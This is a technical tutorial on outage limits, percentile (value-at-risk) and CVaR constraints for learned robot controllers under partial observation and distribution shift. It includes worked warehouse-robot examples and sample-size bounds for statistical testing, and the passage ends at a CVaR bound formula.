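# Chance constraints and percentile guarantees for learned controllers under distribution shift and partial observation

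## What is an outage limit for a learned controller?

A controller, or policy, is a rule that turns what a machine has observed so far into its next action. In a learned controller, the rule's parameters come from data or trial and error instead of being derived by hand. The rule may be a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by inspecting them how often the machine will fail. An outage limit sets a maximum for that frequency. Each complete execution of the controller, called a run or rollout, has a cost, which is a number that measures how badly the run went. A typical outage limit allows the cost to exceed 3 in at most 5% of runs.

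Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels through a warehouse, and a neural network converts images from its front camera into wheel speeds. Each trip from the loading dock to a shelf is one run, and the operators might define the cost of a run as the number of objects the robot hits. The controller stays the same from trip to trip, but the cost varies because parcels differ in weight and people cross the aisle at different moments. The cost is therefore a random quantity, and any requirement on it has to be a requirement on its distribution.

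The camera shows only part of the scene. If a person stands behind a shelf, the image and the wheel speeds are the same as if nobody stood there. This is partial observation, which means that the signals reaching the controller do not determine the state of the system. A separate difficulty is distribution shift, which means that the conditions of deployment differ from those of training or testing. If the operators test the robot in daylight and then run it under lamps on the night shift, the failure frequency they measured in daylight may not hold under the lamps.

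The standard model of partial observation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies how a hidden state changes with each action and how likely each observation is in each state. A planner can use this model to maintain a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given all observations and actions so far. After each action, the planner works out where every possible state would have led, then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) adds a failure limit to a POMDP. It marks certain combinations of state and action as failures and requires that the probability of ever reaching one, computed from the initial belief, stay at or below a chosen bound. Suppose the warehouse robot's belief assigns a 3% probability to a person being behind the shelf, and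 driving on would hit that person. Driving on then carries a 3% failure probability at that step, which reflects the robot's uncertainty about whether someone is there.

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for failures from the reward the controller maximises and to adjust the penalty until the behaviour looks acceptable. But nobody knows in advance what failure rate a penalty of 100, for example, will produce. Moss and colleagues point out that a limit on the failure probability lets users state the acceptable rate directly, as requirements in aviation and finance often do.

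### From an outage limit to a percentile

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, write the cost of a run of $T$ steps as

$$J = c_T(X_T) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t(X_t, U_t),$$

where $X_t$ is the state at step $t$, $U_t$ the action, and $c_t$ the cost that this step adds. The costs depend on the true state, including whatever the camera missed. For tasks that either succeed or fail, $J$ is 0 on success and 1 on failure.

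The outage probability is $P(J > d)$, the probability that a run costs more than a threshold $d$. An outage limit $\varepsilon$ requires

$$P(J > d) \le \varepsilon.$$

A run whose cost is exactly $d$ is acceptable. For a success-or-failure task, setting $d = 0$ makes the outage probability equal to the failure probability.

The limit has a second form, in terms of percentiles. The $\tau$ percentile of the cost (also called the quantile, or in finance the value-at-risk) is the smallest cost that at least a fraction $\tau$ of runs does not exceed:

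$$q_\tau = \inf\{\, y : P(J \le y) \ge \tau \,\}.$$

Limiting the outage probability to $\varepsilon$ is the same as requiring $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$. The proof is short and goes in both directions.

Suppose first that the outage limit holds, so $P(J > d) \le \varepsilon$. Then $P(J \le d) = 1 - P(J > d) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. Since $q_{1-\varepsilon}$ is the smallest $y$ for which $P(J \le y) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, and $d$ meets that condition, $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$.

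Now suppose that $q_{1-\varepsilon} \le d$. A cumulative distribution function is right-continuous, so $q_{1-\varepsilon}$ itself satisfies the inequality in its definition, $P(J \le q_{1-\varepsilon}) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$. The function is also nondecreasing, so $P(J \le d) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, which is equivalent to $P(J > d) \le \varepsilon$.

Nothing in this depends on the shape of the distribution. It holds for smooth costs and for costs that jump, such as a count of objects hit. Here is an invented distribution for the warehouse robot:

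| Objects hit in a run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 80% | 12% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Share of runs with this cost or less | 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The 95th percentile is 2, the lowest cost at which the bottom row reaches 95%. With $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon$ = 5%, the robot meets the limit because 3% of runs have a cost above 2 and the percentile is no higher than 2. With $d = 1$, it fails to meet the limit because 8% of runs have a cost above 1 and the percentile is above 1.

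The percentile form is practical because it uses the same units as the cost. An operator whose threshold is 3 can see that this robot has one object to spare. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also found the percentile easier to train against than the outage probability.

### The mean and the conditional value-at-risk

Most earlier work on training controllers under constraints limited the mean cost instead. For a cost that is never negative, the best bound on the tail that the mean $m$ alone gives is Markov's inequality, $P(J > d) \le m/d$. The mean in the table is 0.38 objects per run, so with $d = 2$ the bound is 19%, while the true outage probability is 3%. To guarantee a 5% limit this way, an engineer would have to reduce the mean to a twentieth of the threshold, which would probably produce a robot that hardly moves.

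The other common measure is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs. Vincent and colleagues define it as an average of percentiles,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 q_\gamma \, d\gamma, \qquad \tau = 1 - \varepsilon.$$

In the table, the worst 5% of runs consist of the 1% that hit ten objects, the 2% that hit three, and 2% taken from those that hit two. Their average is (0.10 + 0.06 + 0.04) / 0.05 = 4. A simpler definition, the average over all runs whose cost is at least $q_\tau$, agrees with the integral when the cost varies smoothly. Here it would include every run that hit two or more objects, which is 8% of runs, and give 3.25.

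The CVaR averages the percentiles from $\tau$ upwards, so it is never below $q_\tau$. Any controller whose CVaR is at most $d$ therefore meets the outage limit, which is why Jung and colleagues describe the CVaR constraint as stricter. However, a controller can meet the outage limit and still violate the CVaR constraint. With $d = 3$, the robot in the table exceeds the threshold in only 1% of runs, but its CVaR is 4.

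The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to a rare disaster. If the run that hits ten objects hit a hundred instead, still at 1% frequency, the mean would rise from 0.38 to 1.28 and the CVaR from 4 to 22, but the 95th percentile would stay at 2. Some critics count this against percentiles. Jung and colleagues think the right choice depends on the purpose, because an insurer setting a premium cares about the size of the bad losses and prefers the CVaR, whereas a company that must guarantee an accident probability for a self-driving car needs the percentile.

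They illustrate the problem with the mean using a driving task in which a car can take either of two paths to its goal. The first path has the lower average cost, but its cost distribution has a longer right tail, and a run along it is more likely to cost over 10. If costs over 10 are catastrophic, a constraint on the average favours the more dangerous path. Suppose the first path costs 2 in 90% of runs and 14 in the other 10%, while the second always costs 6 (these numbers are invented, like those in the table). The averages are 3.2 and 6, and the outage probabilities at a threshold of 10 are 10% and zero. Only the second path meets a 5% outage limit.

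The gap also appears in trained controllers. In simulation, Jung and colleagues had a mobile robot drive to a series of goals for up to 1,000 time steps, with a cost of 1 whenever it touched a wrong object. A standard method that constrains the mean cost kept it near the threshold of 15, but about 35% of runs exceeded 15 in each of the three environments they tried. The method worked as intended, because a limit on the mean does not fix the outage probability. That probability can differ in other tasks because it depends on how skewed the costs are. If the costs were distributed symmetrically around 15, about half of the runs would exceed the threshold.

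### Where the idea comes from

Two fields arrived at this kind of requirement, largely for the same reason: insisting that nothing ever go wrong was too expensive or impossible.

In operations research, Charnes and Cooper (1959) studied planning over time under uncertainty in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, with an industrial example. They looked for decision rules in two steps, first finding the best probability distributions and then approximating them as closely as possible with rules of a prescribed form. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) described their method as one that "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits". They also gave conditions under which such a problem has an equivalent with no random elements. The percentile form of an outage limit is a small instance of this, since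 $q_{1-\varepsilon}$ is a fixed number although $J$ is random. A requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability is still called a "chance constraint".

The word "outage" comes from radio, where a received signal fades as the atmosphere changes and as reflections interfere with one another. *Digital Radio Outage Due to Selective Fading* (1979) states the requirement as the number of seconds, usually in a month of heavy fading, during which the bit error rate may exceed a set level, typically one in a thousand or one in ten thousand for voice circuits. For mobile telephones the main threat was interference from other users on the same frequency, so Yeh and Schwartz (1984), in *Outage Probability in Mobile Telephony Due to Multiple Log-Normal Interferers*, equated outage probability with the probability of unacceptable interference. Engineers needed this probability to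 decide how far apart to place base stations that share a frequency. Linnartz (1992), in *Exact Analysis of the Outage Probability in Multiple-User Mobile Radio*, computed it as the probability that the ratio of the wanted signal's power to the total interfering power falls below the minimum required for reception, which is ten to one in one of his examples. If the cost $J$ is the interfering power divided by the signal power, and $d$ is one tenth, this probability is again $P(J > d)$.

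Some radio problems have no failure-free solution. In *Information theoretic considerations for cellular mobile radio*, Ozarow, Shamai and Wyner (1994) studied channels on which the receiver must decode a message within a fixed delay. They found that when the delay limit matters, these channels have no capacity in Claude Shannon's strict sense, meaning no positive rate at which a good enough code can make errors as rare as one likes. They instead specified the achievable rate together with an outage probability.

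### The outage limit and the confidence

Claims about a tested controller usually include two probabilities that are easy to confuse. For example, a claim might state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail. The 1% is the outage limit $\varepsilon$, the largest fraction of runs that may fail, and the 95% is the confidence $1 - \delta$, which describes the strength of the evidence for the claim.

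Radio engineers were already using a pair of probabilities like this in December 1958, when Barsis, Norton and Rice planned a link between air bases in Morocco and Spain (*Predicting the Performance of Long Distance Tropospheric Communication Circuits*). They wanted a specified quality of service in at least 99% of the hours of a year. Their formula for signal loss was imperfect, so they also calculated the probability that a link built to the formula would meet that target. With one pair of antennas, about 135 watts gave a 50% chance of meeting it. Raising the chance to 95% took 1.5 kilowatts, eleven times the power. At a fixed power, a stricter target was less likely to be met. A 1-kilowatt transmitter had a 97% chance of providing the service in 95% of hours, a 91% chance for 99% of hours, and a 66% chance for 99.99%.

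In that calculation, the second probability covers prediction errors, such as those from terrain that the formula leaves out. When engineers test a controller by running it, the second probability instead covers the possibility that their limited number of runs happened to be unusually easy. Vincent and colleagues therefore define confidence as the probability, over the random test runs, that a bound computed from those runs is correct. They checked their percentile bound on a simulated running robot at a confidence of only 80%, computing it from each of 1,000 fresh batches of 100 runs. Some of the bounds were wrong because they fell below the true percentile, but fewer than the one in five that the method allows.

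In a pass-or-fail test with confidence $1-\delta$, a controller that violates the limit passes with probability at most $\delta$. The probability that a controller which has passed violates the limit can be higher, because it also depends on how many of the tested controllers violate it. Suppose a team tests 100 controllers at 95% confidence, and 90 of them violate the limit. On average, up to 4.5 of those 90 will pass. Even if all ten good controllers pass as well, nearly a third of the approved controllers could be bad.

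The confidence also does not cover distribution shift. Vincent and colleagues' basic bounds assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the randomness of deployment, which they acknowledge never quite holds in practice. If the warehouse robot were tested only in daylight, more test runs would raise the confidence in its daylight failure rate but would not help the operators estimate its failure rate at night.

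## Which failures are counted, and over what randomness?

An outage limit of 1% means little unless it is clear what the 1% is a share of. It could be a share of control steps, runs, sites where a robot might work, or models of the world that still fit the data. A controller can meet one of these limits and badly miss another.

### Per step and per run

Suppose the warehouse robot chooses a new wheel speed 100 times on a trip, and each step carries a 1% chance of a collision. If the steps are independent, the chance of a collision-free trip is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, so 63% of trips include at least one collision. Reducing the trip's failure probability to 1% would require a collision probability of about 0.01% per step. By the same arithmetic, a robot that fails on 1% of its trips and makes 50 trips a day has a 39% chance of at least one failure each day.

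Real steps are rarely independent, since a robot that misjudges the width of an aisle at one step will probably misjudge it at the next. Boole's inequality, or the union bound, holds regardless of the dependence. If $p_t$ is the failure probability at step $t$, then

$$P(\text{failure at some step}) \le \sum_t p_t.$$

The sum of the per-step failure probabilities is an upper bound on the probability that a run fails at least once. The bound can be loose because the sum counts a run once for every step at which it fails. If the failure probability is 1% at each of 100 steps, the sum is 100% and the bound is useless. The true probability could be anywhere from 1%, if the same runs fail at every step, to 100%, if every run fails at exactly one step. With 0.01% per step, the bound is 1%.

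The union bound lets a designer divide a run's limit on failure probability, $\varepsilon$, among the steps in any way that keeps the sum at or below $\varepsilon$. Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because the robot needs almost no allowance in an empty corridor and a lot at a blind corner. Ninety corridor steps at 0.001% and ten corner steps at 0.09% add up to 0.99%, which fits a 1% limit. With equal shares of 0.01%, the robot would have to move very slowly round every corner.

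A controller that keeps replanning can exceed its risk limit for a whole run even when every plan stays within its own limit. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) studies vehicles that plan $N$ steps ahead, carry out only the first step, and then plan again with the new observation. If a run of $T$ steps has a risk limit of $\varepsilon$ and each plan is allowed a proportional share, $\varepsilon N/T$, the risk over the run can reach $\varepsilon N$. This is because each plan may put its whole allowance on its first step, and the next plan then gets a new allowance. With ten-step plans and a 1% limit on a 100-step run, the risk can reach 10%.

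Their remedy is to track collision risk against a single limit for the whole run. After each step, the planner subtracts from the remaining allowance the collision risk of the action it chose, plus the risk of a collision during an emergency stop from wherever that action leads. If no plan fits within what remains, the vehicle brakes. The limit can combine a fixed allowance per task with an allowance per step, which covers requirements such as "at most this probability per million steps". In a simplified driving simulation, the method met its limit without being much too cautious, while the alternatives they tried were either more cautious or broke the limit. However, Huang and colleagues count a stationary vehicle as safe even if something hits it, so their definition of failure would exclude a forklift hitting a robot that had stopped in its path.

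A run can also fail in more than one way. Suppose the robot must arrive on time in half of its runs and stay within its battery allowance in half. It has two routes, one that is always on time but exceeds the allowance, and one that stays within the allowance but is always late. The robot can meet both limits by tossing a coin to choose a route, although no single run is both on time and within the allowance. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses an example of this form to prove that a controller may have to randomise to meet several limits at once. The robot could not meet a joint limit, which requires both conditions in the same run. Separate 5% limits on collisions and on lateness allow up to 10% of runs to fail in one way or the other.

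### Noise, environments and models

An engineer who knows the probabilities of the chance events within one warehouse can compute a percentile over its runs. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, finding the controller with the best percentile reduces to solving a series of simpler problems, each maximising the probability of meeting a fixed threshold.

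Suppose a company sells the robot to 100 warehouses, and it never fails in 90 of them but fails in 20% of runs in the other ten. If all sites make the same number of runs, the pooled failure rate is 2%. That meets a 5% limit, but ten operators see four times the allowed rate. A robot that fails in 4% of runs everywhere has twice the pooled rate but meets the limit at every site. Pooling can hide similar differences within one warehouse, such as between runs where the camera has a clear view and runs where it doesn't.

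Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, therefore take the percentile over the draw of the environment. They developed the idea for predictors, such as a program that identifies animals in photographs from many camera traps, where each trap is an environment. Let $r_e(\pi)$ be the average loss of a predictor or controller $\pi$ in environment $e$, and let $Q$ be the distribution from which environments come. Quantile risk minimisation solves

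$$\min_{\pi,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{e \sim Q}\big(r_e(\pi) \le t\big) \ge \tau.$$

The goal is to find the lowest level $t$ such that the average loss $r_e$ in environment $e$ is at most $t$ for at least a fraction $\tau$ of environments. Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the worst case over environments, and $\tau = 0.5$ gives the median environment. If the loss is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, $r_e$ is the outage probability in environment $e$. The result then contains two percentages, as in "at least 90% of warehouses have a failure rate of at most 5%".

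Eastwood and colleagues reject the average over environments for the reason the ten unlucky warehouses illustrate. They also reject the worst case, because it makes predictors very cautious for the sake of unlikely environments, and because nobody can guarantee performance in arbitrary new environments without restricting how they may differ. But the percentile also requires future environments to come from the same $Q$ as the training environments, which is a strong restriction. More data from each site cannot make up for having too few sites, since their estimate converges to the true percentile only as the number of environments grows. To account for sites worse than those in the training data, their algorithm smooths the observed losses into a curve whose tail extends past the largest one, so the choice of smoothing rule is an assumption about how bad unseen sites can be.

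Uncertainty about the model differs from variation between runs. Suppose engineers are certain that controller A fails in 2% of runs. Controller B never fails if their model of the floor's friction is right and always fails if it is wrong, and they think there is a 2% chance that it is wrong. Each controller then has a 2% chance of failing on the next run. Over 1,000 runs, A will fail about 20 times, whereas B will fail either never or every time. A single test run will show which is true of B, but testing cannot remove A's failures. The standard terms, used in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026), are aleatoric risk, which comes from variation between runs in a known model, and epistemic risk, which comes from not knowing the model.

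### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, applied percentiles to epistemic risk. Their starting point was that a strategy's actual performance often differs a lot from what its designer expected, because the model's parameters are only estimates. The percentile criterion, in the form that Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, give it, is

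$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{M \sim f}\big(R(\pi, M) \ge y\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $M$ is a model, a full set of probabilities for moving between states. $f$ is the posterior distribution, which weights the models by their plausibility given prior assumptions and the data. $R(\pi, M)$ is the expected return, the total reward averaged over runs in model $M$, with later rewards usually counting for less. This literature maximises rewards instead of minimising costs, so the bad tail is at the low end. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the worst case over models, and $\delta = 0.5$ gives the median.

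The quantity $1-\delta$ is a confidence and does not limit how often runs fail. It differs slightly from the confidence of a test because the probability is over models given the data, not over random test data. Since $R$ is an average over runs, a controller can score well on this criterion at 95% confidence and still fail in a third of its runs if the rest go well enough. An engineer who wants an outage guarantee has to replace the expected return with the outage probability.

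Delage and Mannor found that some forms of the problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. In general it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The controller may fall short of $y$ in a fraction $\delta$ of the models, and part of the difficulty is choosing which ones. With 100 equally plausible models and $\delta$ = 5%, there are about 75 million ways to choose five.

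A large number of options alone does not make a problem hard. Route planners face far more, but they can use dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that follow it. Percentiles cannot be combined this way. Suppose a run passes through two places, each with its own unknown friction. Each friction independently has a 4% chance of being bad, which adds a penalty of 1. The 95th percentile of each penalty is 0. But the chance that both places are fine is only $0.96^2$, or about 92%, so the 95th percentile of the total is 1.

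Benyamine and colleagues prove a general version of this for measures that depend only on the distribution of the return and never fall when the return improves. If the unknown model stays fixed throughout a run, the worst case and the best case are the only such measures that satisfy the dynamic programming equations, so CVaR does not satisfy them either.

### Approximating the percentile with a worst case

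Robust Markov decision processes use the worst case to approximate the percentile. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) describes the usual procedure, which uses past observations to build an ambiguity set that contains the true model with probability at least $1-\delta$, then picks the controller whose worst return over that set is highest. Whenever the true model lies in the set, the controller's actual expected return is at least this worst return. The worst return therefore satisfies the constraint in the percentile criterion and is a lower bound on the best possible $y$.

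The set also needs a convenient shape. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) prove that finding the worst case of even one fixed controller can be NP-hard. In the proof, a system moves around a network and earns a reward each time it returns to its starting point, while an imagined opponent sets the transition probabilities to keep the reward low. The opponent can't set the probabilities at each point independently, because those flowing into each point must also add up to one. Finding the lowest possible reward then amounts to deciding whether some loop visits every point exactly once, which is a classic hard problem.

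The usual solution is a rectangular set, which lets the opponent choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. Dynamic programming then works again, but the opponent can choose the worst probabilities for every state and action at once, even if no plausible model combines them. The union bound adds to the caution. All the sets must contain their true probabilities at the same time, so the standard construction divides $\delta$ by the number of state-action pairs. With 50 states, five actions and $\delta$ = 5%, each set must contain its true probabilities with 99.98% confidence.

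*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) shows that the set can be too cautious even with one state and one action. (Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed batch of data.) The action leads to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The states' probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ are unknown and follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, with parameters 10, 10 and 1. The parameters act like counts of past observations, so the outcome with reward −1 has a mean probability of 1/21. The required confidence is 80%.

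Since $p_1 + p_2 = 1 - p_3$, the expected return is

$$0.25\,(1 - p_3) - p_3 = 0.25 - 1.25\,p_3,$$

and only $p_3$ matters. Under this Dirichlet distribution, $p_3$ exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives $x \approx 0.077$, so with 80% probability the expected return is at least $0.25 - 1.25 \times 0.077 \approx 0.153$. Lobo and colleagues report 0.17, perhaps because they estimated the percentile from samples.

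The standard ambiguity set contains every list of probabilities whose absolute differences from the mean add up to no more than a chosen radius. With 100 samples from the posterior, the radius was 0.277. Moving probability from one outcome to another counts twice toward that sum, so at most half the radius, about 0.14, can be moved. In the worst case, all of it moves to the bad outcome, which raises $p_3$ from its rounded mean of 0.04 to 0.18 and lowers the guaranteed return to 0.025. But the probability that $p_3$ exceeds 0.18 is only $0.82^{20}$, about 2%. The engineer therefore gets 98% confidence instead of the requested 80%, and loses about five sixths of the guaranteed return.

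The radius is this large because $p_1$ and $p_2$ have a standard deviation of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for $p_3$, and the set has to contain swings between the first two outcomes. Those swings don't affect the return because both outcomes give the same reward, but the opponent can use the set's width to increase $p_3$ instead.

Behzadian and colleagues had earlier used the same example to argue for a set that is narrow in the direction that affects the return. Their standard set guaranteed −0.06, and their reshaped set guaranteed 0.16. The second figure is slightly above the exact percentile of 0.153, which no valid guarantee can exceed, so sampling error probably inflated it.

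Lobo and colleagues instead take a percentile of the one-step return at each state, without first building a set. This gives a lower bound on the percentile criterion, so it does not conflict with the impossibility result. They also prove that, with plenty of data, the standard set is too wide in some direction by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. At the 95% level, this factor is about 1.9 for five states and 5 for fifty. In tests at $\delta$ = 5%, their method hardly differed from the standard set on a five-state swimming task (68.5 against 67.3) but did much better on a 50-state pest-control task (−4,577 against −6,013). On an inventory task, it scored slightly lower than another method, Soft-Robust (458 against 461).

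### Failures beyond the percentile

The main objection to percentiles, whatever the source of randomness, is that they ignore how bad the failures beyond them are. Here are three invented controllers, with $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon$ = 5%:

| Controller | Cost of a run | Runs above 2 | 95th percentile | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 in 90%, 2 in 6%, 3 in 4% | 4% | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
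| B | 0 in 90%, 2 in 6%, 50 in 4% | 4% | 2 | 40.4 | 50 |
| C | 0 in 80%, 3 in 20% | 20% | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Controllers A and B have the same percentile and both meet the outage limit, but B's CVaR is about 14 times A's.

The objection also applies to a trained controller's behavior. Once a run has passed the threshold, nothing later in it affects the outage probability, so a limit on that probability gives a robot that has already hit three objects no incentive to avoid a fourth. Training could even make the failed runs worse if that saved a little effort in the others. A limit on the CVaR removes this problem, because any increase in cost in the tail raises the average.

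But choosing by CVaR can pick the wrong controller when all failures are equally bad. Suppose the cost is battery use, and a robot that uses more than 2 units stops in the aisle and has to be fetched. Controller C gets stranded in a fifth of its runs and B in only 4%, yet C has by far the lower CVaR. If a task can only succeed or fail, with costs of 0 and 1, the objection to percentiles no longer applies. When a fraction $p \le \varepsilon$ of runs fail, the CVaR is $p/\varepsilon$, which is the failure probability on another scale.

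CVaR also requires costs whose sizes are meaningful, whereas a percentile depends only on their order. Suppose the cost of 50 in B's row stands for an injured worker. B's CVaR depends heavily on that number, and choosing 50 over 500 would be hard to defend, but everybody can agree that an injury is worse than a dented box. This is probably the best reason to keep the percentile when costs mix different kinds of harm.

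A worst-case limit ignores frequency, so it treats A and C as equal. It may also be impossible to meet. Huang and colleagues limit the probability of a collision because the disturbances in their model can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can rule out a collision. However, dynamic programming can handle a worst-case limit, which it can't do for the CVaR over models. Benyamine and colleagues list the difficulty of computing that CVaR as unknown.

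To exclude controller B while keeping the percentile, a designer can add a limit at a higher threshold, such as allowing a cost above 20 in at most 0.1% of runs. Controller A meets both limits, but B fails the new one. Randour and colleagues studied such combinations, for example requiring a journey to take less than 30 minutes in half of all cases and less than an hour in 95%. For a known model and a fixed number of limits, their algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the model for every cost measure they considered except the discounted sum. However many limits the designer adds, they don't restrict how large a cost above the highest threshold can be, and a 0.1% limit takes many more test runs to verify than a 5% one.

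## How many test runs show that the limit is met?

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 20 test runs and none has a cost above the threshold $d$. This is weak evidence that the robot meets a 5% limit, because a robot with an outage probability of 10% gets through 20 runs without a failure 12% of the time. Fifty-nine runs without a failure are much better evidence, because a robot with an outage probability above 5% has less than a 5% chance of achieving that ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$).

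In general, a controller that fails in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs gets through $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a confidence of $1-\delta$, this has to be at most $\delta$. Taking logarithms, with $\tau = 1-\varepsilon$, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln \tau}.$$

| Runs needed, with no failures | 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
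|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 99% confidence | 90 | 459 | 4,603 |
| 99.9% confidence | 135 | 688 | 6,905 |

At 95% confidence, the required number of runs is roughly $3/\varepsilon$. Reducing the chance of a wrong approval from 5% to 0.1% takes a little over twice as many runs, while the same reduction in the outage limit takes about fifty times as many.

The formula does not include any property of the robot. Vincent and colleagues stress that the system's complexity does not affect the number of runs needed, so a neural network with millions of parameters needs the same 59 runs as a thermostat. The runs can take place in a simulator or on a real warehouse floor. They must be independent and come from the same distribution as the runs in service, although a stricter percentile can make up for a simulator that is wrong by a known amount. Fifty-nine trips on one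 quiet Sunday would be a poor test because they all share that Sunday's conditions. To show that 95% of warehouses meet some standard, the company would need 59 randomly chosen warehouses that all meet it.

### Ranked costs and the binomial distribution

The percentile bound that Vincent and colleagues use also covers tests in which some runs fail. Statisticians have known this bound since 1945, but few people who test robots seem to know it. We write $J_{(k)}$ for the $k$th lowest cost among the $n$ runs. The aim is to find a rank $k$ for which $J_{(k)}$ is very probably at or above the true percentile $q_\tau$.

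Let $N$ be the number of test runs whose cost is strictly below $q_\tau$. By the definition of the percentile, each run has a probability of at most $\tau$ of costing less than $q_\tau$, so $N$ follows a binomial distribution with a success probability of at most $\tau$. The $k$th lowest cost is too low only if at least $k$ runs cost less than $q_\tau$. Therefore

$$P\big(J_{(k)} \ge q_\tau\big) = P(N \le k-1) \ge B(k-1;\, n, \tau),$$

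where

$$B(j;\, n, p) = \sum_{i=0}^{j} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

is the probability of at most $j$ successes in $n$ trials. The engineer takes the smallest $k$ for which $B(k-1;\,n,\tau)$ is at least $1-\delta$. This rank depends only on $n$, $\tau$ and $\delta$, so the engineer can work it out before the first run.

For the 95th percentile at 95% confidence, 100 runs give a rank of 99, so the bound is the second-highest cost. With 1,000 runs, it is the 39th-highest. If the engineer uses the highest cost, $k = n$, the condition becomes $1 - \tau^n \ge 1-\delta$, which is the formula for $n$ above. So if the highest cost in 59 runs is 2, the operators can claim with 95% confidence that the 95th percentile is at most 2, without having chosen a threshold beforehand.

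If the test records only success or failure, the matching result is the one-sided bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is

$$\bar p = \max\{\, p : B(k;\, n, p) \ge \delta \,\},$$

the highest failure probability at which a result this good would still have a chance of at least $\delta$. The bound is too low only when the test produces one of the lowest failure counts, whose combined probability under the true rate is below $\delta$. It is therefore wrong with probability less than $\delta$, whatever the true rate is.

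With no failures, the bound simplifies to $1-\delta^{1/n}$, which is 4.95% for 59 runs at 95% confidence. One failure in 59 runs raises it to 7.8%. Many textbook formulas for this problem don't guarantee the stated confidence. The Wald interval, for example, is the measured rate plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error. When no run fails, the rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero.

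For a fixed threshold $d$, the percentile bound and the Clopper-Pearson bound lead to the same decision. The cost $J_{(k)}$ is at or below $d$ exactly when at most $n-k$ runs have a cost above $d$, so both bounds set a maximum number of failures.

### Good controllers that fail the test

A test that allows no failures often rejects good controllers. If the robot's true failure rate is 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, it gets through 59 runs without a failure only 55% of the time. Permitting some failures in a longer test makes a rejection less likely while keeping the confidence at 95%:

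| Failures allowed | Runs needed for a 5% limit | Chance that a controller with a 1% failure rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

A team with a good controller should probably plan for about 181 runs. If the controller's true failure rate is 4%, the test would have to be far longer, because a 1,000-run test allows only 38 failures and the controller would fail 40 times on average.

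The team has to choose a row before testing starts. Suppose it sees one failure in 59 runs and continues to 93 in the hope of using the next row. A robot with a 5% failure rate now has two chances to pass. It has a 4.8% chance of passing at 59 runs, and a 2.6% chance of failing once in those runs and then passing at 93. The total is about 7.5%, so the test no longer has 95% confidence, and further extensions would lower the confidence more.

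### Why a percentile needs no worst cost

Neither bound depends on how bad a run could be. This is an advantage over finite-test bounds on the mean or the CVaR, which require some assumption about the worst outcomes.

Suppose a robot causes no damage in 1,000 test runs, but one run in a million starts a fire that costs a billion dollars. The fire adds 1,000 dollars to the mean cost per run, and the test has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Any upper bound on the mean claimed after the test would be false if the fire were expensive enough. The cost of the fire doesn't affect the 95th percentile, so it can't make a bound on that percentile false.

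To bound the mean or the CVaR, Vincent and colleagues therefore assume a worst possible cost $J_{\max}$. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a measured distribution can be from the true one. With confidence $1-\delta$, the measured share of runs at or below a given cost exceeds the true share by at most

$$e = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and this holds for every cost at once. A fraction $e$ of all runs might therefore belong at the worst possible cost without having shown up in the test. The CVaR bound assumes that they do:

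$$\overline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\left[\, e\,J_{\max} + \Big(\frac{k}{n} - e - \tau\Big) J_{(k)} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} J_{(i)} \right],$$

where $k$ is the smallest rank with $k/n \ge \tau + e$. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives the bound on the mean.

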